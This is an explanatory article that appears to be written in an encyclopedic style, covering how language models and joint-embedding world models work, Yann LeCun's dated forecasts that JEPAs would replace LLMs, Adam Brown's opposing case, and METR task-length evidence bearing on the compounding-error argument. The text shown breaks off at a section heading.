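# Forecasts that joint-embedding world models would replace autoregressive language models

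## What are language models and joint-embedding world models?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued since 2022 that this method will not reach human-level intelligence and that systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan will replace LLMs within a few years. The companies that make the leading language models have continued to build them.

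In a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, LeCun again ruled out getting to human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". He proposes replacing them with the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and in 2025 he co-founded a startup, AMI Labs, to build world models. Language models and JEPAs are both neural networks that learn by prediction, but they differ in what they predict and how they turn a prediction into an output.

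### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mathematically it is a way of assigning a probability to any sequence of tokens. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, starts from the identity that makes this practical, in which the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

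P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "cup" 0.01 after "the", and "fell" 0.02 after "the cup". The phrase "the cup fell" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000. The identity is exact for any distribution over sequences. The only approximation is in the neural network's estimates of the factors.

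*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how language models are trained. At each position in a training text, the network receives the preceding tokens and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the log-probability of the actual next token, summed over all the texts. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the texts themselves supply the correct answers, so nobody has to label them.

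To generate text, a program runs the trained network in a loop. Given "The robot picked up the", the network might assign a probability of 0.2 to "cup" and 0.1 to "box", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities (called sampling). It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process on the longer context, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. "Autoregressive" means that the output is fed back in as input. This method is older than neural language models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the earlier N-gram models, which estimated the next word by counting what had followed the same few words in a body of text.

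During training, a language model's context is always real text, but when the model writes, its context also includes its own earlier output, with any mistakes it made. LeCun's best-known argument against language models starts from this difference.

### How a JEPA learns

A vocabulary is finite, so a network can list a probability for every possible next token. Nobody knows how to make a useful list of probabilities for every possible next frame of a video, as LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He proposes predicting an embedding of the frame instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) introduced the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes predictions in this way.

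Take two related pieces of data, x and y: say, a video with some patches blanked out, and the contents of those patches. A context encoder turns x into an embedding, and a target encoder does the same for y. A predictor then receives the embedding of x and outputs a guess at the embedding of y. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, measures how far the guess falls from the actual embedding:

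loss = ‖ Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc′(y) ‖²

Here Enc is the context encoder, Enc′ is the target encoder and Pred is the predictor. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They cut each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, dropped some of the blocks and gave the context encoder the rest. The predictor also received markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and only its guesses for those blocks counted towards the loss. (They added up absolute differences where the formula above has squares, a small variation.)

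JEPAs are attractive because the encoder can leave out details. In LeCun's example, a video shows a car approaching a fork in the road. A good embedding would keep the car's position, direction and speed, and drop the roadside trees, which no predictor could get right anyway. The drawback is that a JEPA does not output its prediction as a picture or sentence. LeCun accepts this in the 2022 paper, where he calls the design non-generative. Producing words or images requires attaching another network.

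At the fork, the car may go left or right. LeCun's general design handles this uncertainty by giving the predictor an extra input, a latent variable z, that can represent the information missing from x. For example, z could be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Varying z produces a set of plausible futures. But z has to be small. If it were as large as the target embedding, the predictor could copy the answer from z without using the video, and the loss would be zero for any future. V-JEPA 2's formulas have no such variable, so the model makes a single prediction for each missing block. This is a significant simplification of LeCun's proposal, since he had listed the ability to represent several outcomes as a key issue for world models.

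### Collapse, and two ways to prevent it

Training can reduce the distance between guess and target by improving the predictor or by making the targets trivial. If both encoders output the same list of zeros for every video, a predictor that always outputs zeros is never wrong. Researchers call this failure representation collapse. Next-token prediction is not vulnerable in the same way, because its targets are actual tokens, which the network cannot change.

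Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if a language model's internal state is constant, the error in predicting its next state is zero, but the best token predictions from that state use only each token's overall frequency in the language and ignore the context. A low embedding loss therefore shows very little unless the embeddings are known to carry information.

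One remedy, used by Assran and colleagues, is a slowly updated target encoder, whose weights are a running average of the context encoder's past weights. A "stop-gradient" lets training adjust the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, but prevents it from adjusting the target encoder directly to make the targets easier to predict. This works in practice, though nobody seems to have a full account of why. A constant output would still give zero loss, so the loss itself does not rule out collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

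The other remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises embeddings for bunching together:

loss = ‖ Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y) ‖² + λ × R

R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. With this term, a single encoder can serve for both x and y. LeCun's 2022 paper favoured a penalty called VICReg, which keeps each entry of the embedding varying across a batch of examples and pushes the correlations between entries towards zero. Maes and colleagues used a newer one, SIGReg, in LeWorldModel, a small model with 15 million parameters. SIGReg pushes the embeddings as a whole to follow a bell curve in every direction. That is hard to test directly in many dimensions, so the method projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and runs a standard one-dimensional test on each, all of which a constant embedding fails. λ is the only setting that needs real tuning, whereas the closest earlier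 method had six.

An older approach, contrastive training, shows the network mismatched pairs and trains it to keep their embeddings apart. LeCun argued against it in 2022, saying that the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the embedding.

### How a JEPA plans

A model that fills in blanked-out video cannot choose an action, because nothing in it represents actions. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, paired with a record of the arm's movements. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the hand's position (three), its orientation (three) and the gripper (one). The predictor takes the current embedding, the state of the arm and an action, and outputs the embedding of the next frame. This "action-conditioned" predictor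 makes latent planning possible, which means choosing actions by comparing embeddings.

Suppose the arm has to move a cup across a table.

1. A camera photographs the table, and the encoder turns the photograph into an embedding. The same encoder processes a photograph of the goal.
2. The program draws a large number of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the embedding that should follow the first action, then feeds that embedding back in to compute the next, and so on to the end of the sequence.
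4. The program measures how far each final embedding lies from the goal embedding. It keeps the closest few candidates, draws new ones resembling them, and repeats this for several rounds.
5. The arm carries out the first action of the winning sequence. The camera takes a new photograph, and planning starts again from there.

This loop requires no reward or demonstration of the task, and the networks' weights stay fixed throughout. Whatever intelligence the system has lies in the predictor and the search. The search can require a lot of computation. In one comparison, Assran and colleagues drew 800 candidates per round for ten rounds to look a single action ahead.

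Replanning after every step guards against drift, the buildup of errors when a predictor runs on its own output, whether it predicts embeddings or words. In Hong's toy example, which uses a single number in place of an embedding, even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of 1 after one step and about 4.3 after eight. Long plans are also harder to search for because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

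For these reasons, the planning demonstrated so far tends to be short or to rely on help. For the V-JEPA 2 robot to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, people had to supply three goal photographs, showing the cup in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps, and the search found the movements to reach each goal. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) shortens the plan in simulated block-stacking tasks by treating a complete skill, such as moving a block, as one action, so that a single prediction covers 256 motor commands.

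### LeCun's 2022 proposal

JEPA is only one part of *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which LeCun presents as a position paper that assembles mostly existing ideas. The paper sketches a whole agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of a proposed series of actions. A cost module rates the "discomfort" of each predicted state as a single number. One part of this module is hard-wired for basic drives such as avoiding damage, and another, the critic, learns to predict future costs. An actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand. The agent can also act by reflex, directly from perception, and can train its reflexes to imitate the results of its planning. LeCun uses the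 term "objective-driven AI" for systems that choose actions by searching for those that best meet a stated objective.

He wanted the world model to predict embeddings because most of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. His examples are the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. A model that must produce every pixel has to account for these details, whereas a JEPA can learn to discard them. He also expected that JEPAs could be stacked, with a lower level predicting fine detail over short periods and a higher level predicting coarser facts further ahead. An agent could then plan a long task in outline and fill in the steps later.

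The planners in V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel include only part of this design: perception, a world model, a search over actions, and a fixed cost function equal to the distance from the goal. They have no configurator, critic or hierarchy of levels. Their results are much stronger evidence about whether JEPA is a good way to learn to predict than about whether the complete agent would work.

### JEPAs, world models and transformers

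"World model" is a broader term than "JEPA", though people often use the two interchangeably. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun defines a world model as anything that takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds that the term is also used more loosely, for internal representations that only capture regularities and provide no separate way to simulate an action.

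Even under the stricter meaning, JEPA is one of several approaches. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into three. Latent-dynamics models predict how a compact state changes over time, and typically learn that state by reconstructing camera images. Generative world models produce the future as video or 3D scenes. JEPAs predict embeddings without reconstructing anything. Of the 163 surveyed papers that built a system, only five used a JEPA. The survey left out work on representations without actions, which excludes a good deal of JEPA research, but the imbalance is still large. A breakthrough in world models would therefore not necessarily be a breakthrough for JEPA. Some JEPAs also aren't world models in LeCun's sense. V-JEPA 2 became one only when it gained a predictor that takes actions.

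The transformer is a design for the neural network itself, built around self-attention, a mechanism that compares the elements of an input with one another. Language models and JEPAs both use transformers. In V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, and LeWorldModel's predictor even works autoregressively, producing each embedding from those before it with later ones masked. LeCun is therefore not forecasting the end of the transformer, and the term "autoregressive" alone does not distinguish language models from JEPAs. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) show in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that next-token prediction can itself be written as a JEPA, with the beginning of a document as x and its continuation as y, though they consider it a poor one.

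## What was predicted, by whom and for when?

LeCun's best-known forecast is that within five years nobody sensible will still be using language models. He made the earliest dated version at a debate in New York in March 2023, which puts the deadline at March 2028. In October 2025 he was still saying five years, which moved the deadline to October 2030. In his main talks in 2026, he criticized language models as harshly as ever but set no date for replacing them.

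| Date | Occasion | What LeCun said | Condition | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Even a "GPT 5000" will never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Training on text alone | None |
| June 2022 | Position paper | Proposes an architecture for autonomous agents | None | None |
| 24 March 2023 | Debate in New York | In five years nobody in their right mind will be using autoregressive models | None | March 2028 |
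| May 2023 | Northeastern University | "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them" | None | May 2028 |
| October 2024 | Indian magazine interview | In six or seven years "we will know if we are on a good path" to animal-level intelligence | Current theories work and no big obstacles appear | 2030 to 2031 |
| January 2025 | Davos | A new paradigm will emerge "within the next three to five years" | At first none; later, "if the plan that we're working on succeeds" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
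| January 2025 | Davos, same session | In five years nobody in their right mind will use LLMs as the central component of an AI system | None | January 2030 |
| January 2025 | Davos, same session | LLMs are "not going to be with us five years from now" | None | January 2030 |
| April 2025 | Newsweek interview | "we'll have a much better paradigm" | "if we can make this work within three to five years" | April 2028 to April 2030 |
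| 10 September 2025 | New York University seminar | "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" | None | None |
| 17 September 2025 | MIT symposium | The world model will be "the key component of future AI systems" | None | None |
| 27 October 2025 | Seoul symposium | "LLMs will become obsolete within five years"; JEPA-based designs will be mainstream in five years at most | None | October 2030 |
| December 2025 | Podcast | Scaling LLMs up to superintelligence is "just never going to work" | None | None |
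| 1 April 2026 | Brown University | Within five years, "on a good path towards human intelligence" but not there | "At the very best" | April 2031 |
| July 2026 | RAISE summit, Paris | For real-world signals, LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" | None | None |
| 12 October 2026 | Seoul | The next breakthrough will come from world models, not LLMs | None | None |

### 2022: a proposal without a date

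LeCun's 2022 position paper sets no date for the end of language models. According to ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, the paper "implied if not articulated" that most big AI projects would fall short of human-level intelligence, though LeCun expressed his scepticism clearly in an interview with ZDNET. Other coverage that year was no more specific. Meta, his employer at the time, wrote in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) that researchers were "still very far" from machines that learn as well as people.

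Other researchers were split over what should happen to language models. In MIT Technology Review's *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* (2022), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agreed with LeCun that these models could not be enough on their own, because they lacked memory and internal models of the world. Natasha Jaques, then at Google Brain, thought they should keep a role and found it odd that LeCun's proposal left out language. The article reported that LeCun expected his approach to give machines common sense "one day".

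LeCun's most quoted remark of the year came before the paper, in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He believed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, however powerful it was. This is a claim about a limit on what such a model can learn, and people might go on using language models for decades even if it were true.

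The podcast's one rough timescale is LeCun's remark that he could accept it taking "five or 10 years" for other researchers to see that learning world models by self-supervision was the right approach. He had already waited for researchers to accept convolutional networks. In the mid-2000s, he recalled, hand-engineered vision methods were beating them because datasets were small and computers slow, and people changed their minds once both improved. That history is a good reason to take his unpopular opinions seriously, but it gives less reason to trust his dates. He built the first of these networks in the late 1980s, as Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and by his own account to Manyika they became very popular for image recognition only in 2013.

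### 2023 to 2025: always five years away

In the New York debate, LeCun attached no condition to the forecast and did not say what would replace language models. He repeated the forecast almost word for word at Northeastern University in May 2023, adding that "things that are better" would replace them, according to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*.

In the same notes, LeCun listed three challenges for AI "over the next decade or so": learning to represent and predict the world, learning to reason, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions. These are the main ingredients of the system he wanted to replace language models with, so if they needed a decade, a partial version would have to be good enough to replace language models in half that time. The notes also mention adding a planner or a chain of thought (written-out intermediate steps) to a language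 model, and include the comment that "these can solve the problem". It's unclear whether this was LeCun's view or the attendee's. If it was LeCun's, he was forecasting the end of language models that only predict tokens, and a language model with planning added might have counted as one of the better things he expected to replace them.

At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun gave three different versions of his forecast in a single session. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*, he first said that a new paradigm would emerge in three to five years and would probably not be "generative in the sense that we understand it today". When an audience member asked where AI would be in five years, he gave language models a shelf life of three to five years and said that nobody in their right mind would use them after that, "at least not as the central component of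 an AI system". That qualification is garbled in the transcript, so the wording here comes from AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). Later, answering a question about language models that fake good behaviour, he dropped the qualification and said that they would be gone in five years.

If by 2030 a world model does the planning in every AI assistant and a language model turns the plan into sentences, the "central component" forecast would be right and the New York forecast wrong. The qualification probably clarifies what LeCun had meant all along. At Northeastern he had already compared language models to the small brain areas that handle language, as opposed to the prefrontal cortex, "where we think", and he made the same comparison at Davos. It implies that language models would still handle language while another system took over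 the thinking. But he also gave the unqualified forecast to the same audience, so it would be generous to judge him only on the qualified one, which is easier to meet.

The change of date looks more like a revision. At Davos, 22 months after New York, LeCun again set the outer limit five years away. The original limit, March 2028, falls near the early end of the new range, so he had not contradicted himself. But he had given himself up to 22 more months without presenting this as a change.

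Davos also brought in a condition. LeCun expected the new systems within three to five years if his team's plan succeeded on the timetable they hoped for. He didn't attach this condition to the disappearance of language models, but it must apply there too, because people are unlikely to give up a useful tool before they have a better one. (He made one forecast with a much closer deadline in the same session: human-level AI would not arrive within two years, that is, by January 2027.)

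The prediction in Newsweek's April 2025 interview that language models would be "largely obsolete within five years" is the magazine's paraphrase, as *Yann LeCun on JEPA* shows in its excerpt. LeCun himself said only that if the work on JEPA succeeds, there will be a better paradigm. This restates the Davos condition, now applied to JEPA, and commits him to very little.

He sounded much surer that autumn. In slides for a September seminar at New York University, he called autoregressive models "doomed", PPC Land reported. A week later he told an MIT audience that world models would become the key component of AI systems, according to MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*. At Davos he had said what would lose the central place but had been vaguer about what would replace it. He gave no date for either of the autumn predictions.

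In a speech in Seoul in October 2025, LeCun predicted that JEPA-based architectures would be mainstream within a few years, five at most, according to The Financial News' *Current AI Understands the Physical World Less Than a Cat* (2025). He attached no condition. AIwire reported that he had recommended joint-embedding designs over generative ones in Paris that February, but Seoul seems to be the first time he said the JEPA would win and gave a deadline. The reporter paraphrased the JEPA prediction, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

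The Seoul forecast came 31 months after the New York one and moved the deadline back by the same amount, from March 2028 to October 2030. The two forecasts are logically compatible, since anything obsolete by March 2028 will also be obsolete in October 2030. But someone who still stood by March 2028 would have told the Seoul audience "within two and a half years". Scoring only the latest version would be a mistake, because if its author renews a five-year forecast every year or two, the latest deadline never arrives and the forecast can never fail.

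### 2026: the date drops out

LeCun's 2026 timeline concerns a different question, how quickly his own approach will mature. In an April lecture, he said the most he hoped for in five years was to be convinced that researchers were on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thought it would almost certainly be harder than expected, as it had been for 70 years. He also called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

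He had been slightly more hopeful in the 2024 interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, where he thought human-level intelligence might come "within the decade" with luck. Neither estimate contradicts the replacement forecast, since a system could be far from human-level and still be better than a language model. But the forecast requires the new approach to be good enough to displace language models everywhere by about 2030, when its inventor might only just be convinced that it was heading in the right direction.

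LeCun also spoke that year about what language models can and cannot do. At the RAISE summit he acknowledged that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless for video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In a podcast that the French Tech Journal summarised, he described them as a dead end for human-level intelligence "despite being useful products". In Seoul in October he said that the method behind them does very well in programming and mathematics, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also accepted in the Seoul talk that AI can already prove theorems, but maintained that language models lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

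These remarks amount to a claim that language models work for language, code and mathematics, and that the next advance will come from something else. This is narrower than the claim LeCun made in New York, and it could be true even if billions of people were still using language models in 2030. He hasn't said that he has given up the stronger forecast, and leaving a date out of a few talks is weak evidence that he has. Until he withdraws the dated versions, it seems fair to hold him to them.

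Alex LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs and Yann LeCun's closest business colleague, has been more explicit than LeCun. He told TechCrunch in July 2026 that world models complement language models and do not replace them, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. Robo Rhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong* quotes LeBrun's March 2026 prediction that within six months every company would be calling itself a world model to raise money.

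### Adam Brown's case for language models

Adam Brown, a physicist who works on Google's Gemini models, argued the opposing case in a December 2025 debate with LeCun, which Janna Levin moderated for Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. In an opening round of quick questions, Levin asked whether language models understand meaning. Brown answered "yes" and LeCun "sort of".

Brown argued that a task as simple as predicting the next token could produce intelligence if prediction error were reduced on a large enough scale, The Decoder reported. He compared it to evolution, which has produced great complexity through the simple rule of favouring whatever leaves more offspring. As evidence that training had already produced intelligence, he cited Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are new each year and so were not in the training data. In 2025 Google's system outscored all but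 about the top dozen human contestants, according to *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of the debate. Brown also cited research that traces the computations inside language models and finds pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign of progress slowing down, while LeCun said it was saturating.

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that text is much easier to predict than the physical world, and compared the amount of data language models need with what a small child takes in. Brown thought efficiency was irrelevant. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he said that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, yet nobody concludes that the cat is cleverer. Chess programs beat grandmasters despite playing far more games.

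Brown is right that slow learners can end up ahead. But the chess example has limited relevance to physical tasks, because a program can generate any number of games at almost no cost, whereas experience of handling plates and furniture is expensive to collect. The Olympiad results are strong evidence against LeCun's statement at Davos, eleven months earlier, that language models are incapable of reasoning, but they do not address his main complaint, which was about the physical world.

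The most concrete test to come out of the debate is whether a robot controlled by a language model can do household chores. LeCun observed that there were still no robots that could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, which is evidence about the state of robotics in 2025. Thoughtful Technologist's summary contains a stronger claim, that a language model will *never* be able to do this. That claim is a forecast, and a robot that did these chores under the control of a language model would refute it.

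Brown gave no date or probability for his view that language models would not be replaced. His one dated forecast was that AI could become conscious by around 2036 if progress continued at its current pace. That would be hard to check, and he admitted that current theories of consciousness "all kind of suck".

The Decoder points out that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made criticisms of language models similar to LeCun's for over a decade, but Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic. If language models stopped improving, Marcus could claim to have been right even if JEPA failed.

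### Markets and outside forecasts

There seems to be no prediction market or public wager on whether language models will be replaced. The closest is a FutureSearch forecast from August 2026, which gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. AMI Labs itself must release the system and compare it with language models (beating other world models doesn't count), and the result must be widely recognised or independently verified. The forecaster, who admits to believing in language models, thinks most of the 21% comes from areas where those models are weak, such as planning from video.

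FutureSearch's numbers imply that AMI Labs has well below a 21% chance of bringing about the replacement by March 2028, because winning one benchmark is a far smaller achievement than making language models obsolete. FutureSearch's median date for the company's first public release is also March 2028, when the New York forecast expires. Another organisation could bring about the replacement first.

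People have bet on another of LeCun's forecasts, his October 2023 claim that open-source AI models would "soon become unbeatable". The claim was too vague to bet on as written, so Manifold's play-money market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* set a deadline of the end of 2025. Open models had to be decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones, as judged by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The market resolved to "no". This counts only slightly against LeCun's timing, because he chose neither the deadline nor the judge.

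### The claims to score

The replacement forecast needs the same treatment. It bundles together several claims, some of which could come true without the others:

1. *Language models lose their central place.* The deadline is March 2028 in the earliest version and October 2030 in the latest. The central component is the part of a system that works out what to do, so a language model that only puts another component's plan into words isn't central. "Nobody in their right mind" is hyperbole. A fair test is whether most of the leading general-purpose assistants and agents have moved to something else.
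2. *A better paradigm appears.* LeCun's first statement at Davos gives this until January 2030, without conditions. The new kind of system doesn't have to be in wide use, but it does have to work, and to beat the leading language models at reasoning and planning in a comparison that outsiders can check.
3. *The new paradigm is joint-embedding.* The deadline is October 2030. Language models could lose their place to a generative world model, or to a design that nobody has thought of yet, and this claim would then be false even though LeCun was right about everything else.
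4. *Language models cannot reason, plan, remember or understand the physical world.* This list comes from Davos and has no deadline. Each of the four abilities needs its own verdict. LeCun also varied the strength of the claim, saying first that current systems "really don't do very well" at these things and then that language models are "not capable of any of this".

The fourth claim, about reasoning, depends on what counts as a language model. LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, no success by such a system could count against him. But his forecasts were about the products that people use, including ChatGPT, and at Davos he dismissed the additions that companies were making to language models as "warts" and said that the job would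 ultimately have to be done differently. So the claim is wrong if a language model reasons well with the help of such additions, but not if a different kind of network does the reasoning and the language model only reports the answer.

The list omits the claim that scaling up language models will never lead to human-level intelligence. The claim has no deadline, so it could be refuted but never confirmed, and researchers disagree about what human-level intelligence is.

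The verdicts have these meanings:

- *Borne out*: the predicted thing has happened, by the deadline if there is one. A claimed limit is borne out only as of the date of scoring, because a later model may overcome it.
- *Failed*: the deadline has passed and the thing has not happened or, for a claimed limit, language models clearly do what LeCun said they could not.
- *On course to fail*: the deadline is still ahead, but events are moving the other way and only an abrupt reversal would rescue the forecast.
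- *Open*: the evidence is mixed or thin, and the claim could still go either way.
- *Too vague to score*: reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the claim had come true.

Where LeCun gave several deadlines for the same claim, each forecast should be judged separately. The New York forecast, for example, will have failed if most leading systems still depend on language models in March 2028, even if those models are obsolete by October 2030.

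## Do the arguments from compounding error and data volume hold?

LeCun backs his forecasts with two numerical arguments. One is that a language model's small errors accumulate until any long answer is wrong. The other is that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through sight than a language model gets from all the text on the internet. The first argument identifies a real weakness but assumes a fixed error rate. In practice, the rate has fallen fast enough that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every few months. The second is a good reason to train on more than text, but it doesn't favor JEPA over next-token prediction.

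### The formula and its assumptions

The error argument takes up part of one slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then safe with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

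With e = 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun also calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on three assumptions. One is that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. At e = 0.001, a 10,000-token answer contains ten errors on average. If one answer in ten contains a hundred errors and the rest contain none, the average is the same, but 90% of answers are right instead of the 0.005% expected with independent errors.

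The formula also assumes that e is the same for every token. In real text, the preceding words almost determine many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, while the whole answer depends on a few others. The number of tokens is therefore larger than the number of places where the model could easily go wrong.

The third assumption is that a model never recovers from a mistake. LeCun's slide shows all possible token sequences as a tree containing a smaller tree of correct answers, and a path that leaves the smaller tree cannot return to it. This is true by definition if "correct" means free of any mistake. But someone who asks for a proof or a program will usually accept working that includes a mistake, as long as the model notices it and the final result is right.

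If a model catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors, its chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and c = 0.99, only one token in 100,000 does lasting damage, and a 10,000-token answer succeeds about 90% of the time. At 100,000 tokens, success falls to 37%, and at a million it is 0.005% again. Repairing 99% of errors allows answers a hundred times longer with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with length. LeCun is therefore partly right, because models can handle ever longer work only if their uncorrected error rate keeps falling.

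Fridman suggested that a model's training data might pull it back towards the truth, since the truth is well represented there. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but those prompts are a tiny share of all possible prompts, and an unfamiliar one can produce nonsense. This is a different argument from compounding error, because an unfamiliar prompt can spoil a five-word answer as easily as a long one.

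The compounding-error formula also applies to JEPAs, which drift when they predict several steps ahead. V-JEPA 2's planner corrects for this drift by taking a new photograph after every action, and a language model does much the same when it runs a program's tests after each change to the code.

### Did LeCun accept a remedy?

The apparent concession in the Northeastern notes, about adding a planner or a chain of thought, is probably the note-taker's own comment, because it is in an unattributed sub-point, while most of the surrounding points begin with "He says" or "He predicts". Further down, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* follows the slides more closely, and its entry on diverging errors reads "Not fixable with current architecture", which matches LeCun's own slide from ten months later.

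LeCun did make a narrower concession to Fridman, who asked whether a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris. He said it could, down to the level of detail that words can express, if developers trained it on such plans. For finer detail, such as how to stand up from a chair, he thought a system would need something like a JEPA. He still maintained that language models could not plan for situations unlike those in their training.

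The slide's conclusion also depends heavily on what counts as "a major redesign." Reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to write out and check intermediate steps, might count as one. If they do, the conclusion could still hold, but it no longer applies to the systems people now use. If they don't, their record on long tasks is direct evidence about whether errors compound as LeCun expected.

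### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and the agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure difficulty. The agents usually work several times faster than people.

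GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a figure METR corrected from an initial 14.5. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable figures at that level. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks.

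METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon.

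The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A plausible systematic error, however, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A larger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report from work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The models also did badly on the new METR tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom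 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This evidence falls well short of showing that AI can do a week of any office job. But a horizon that doubles several times in a row, even on tidy tasks, is hard to reconcile with the claim that compounding error cannot be fixed.

### Does success still fall with length?

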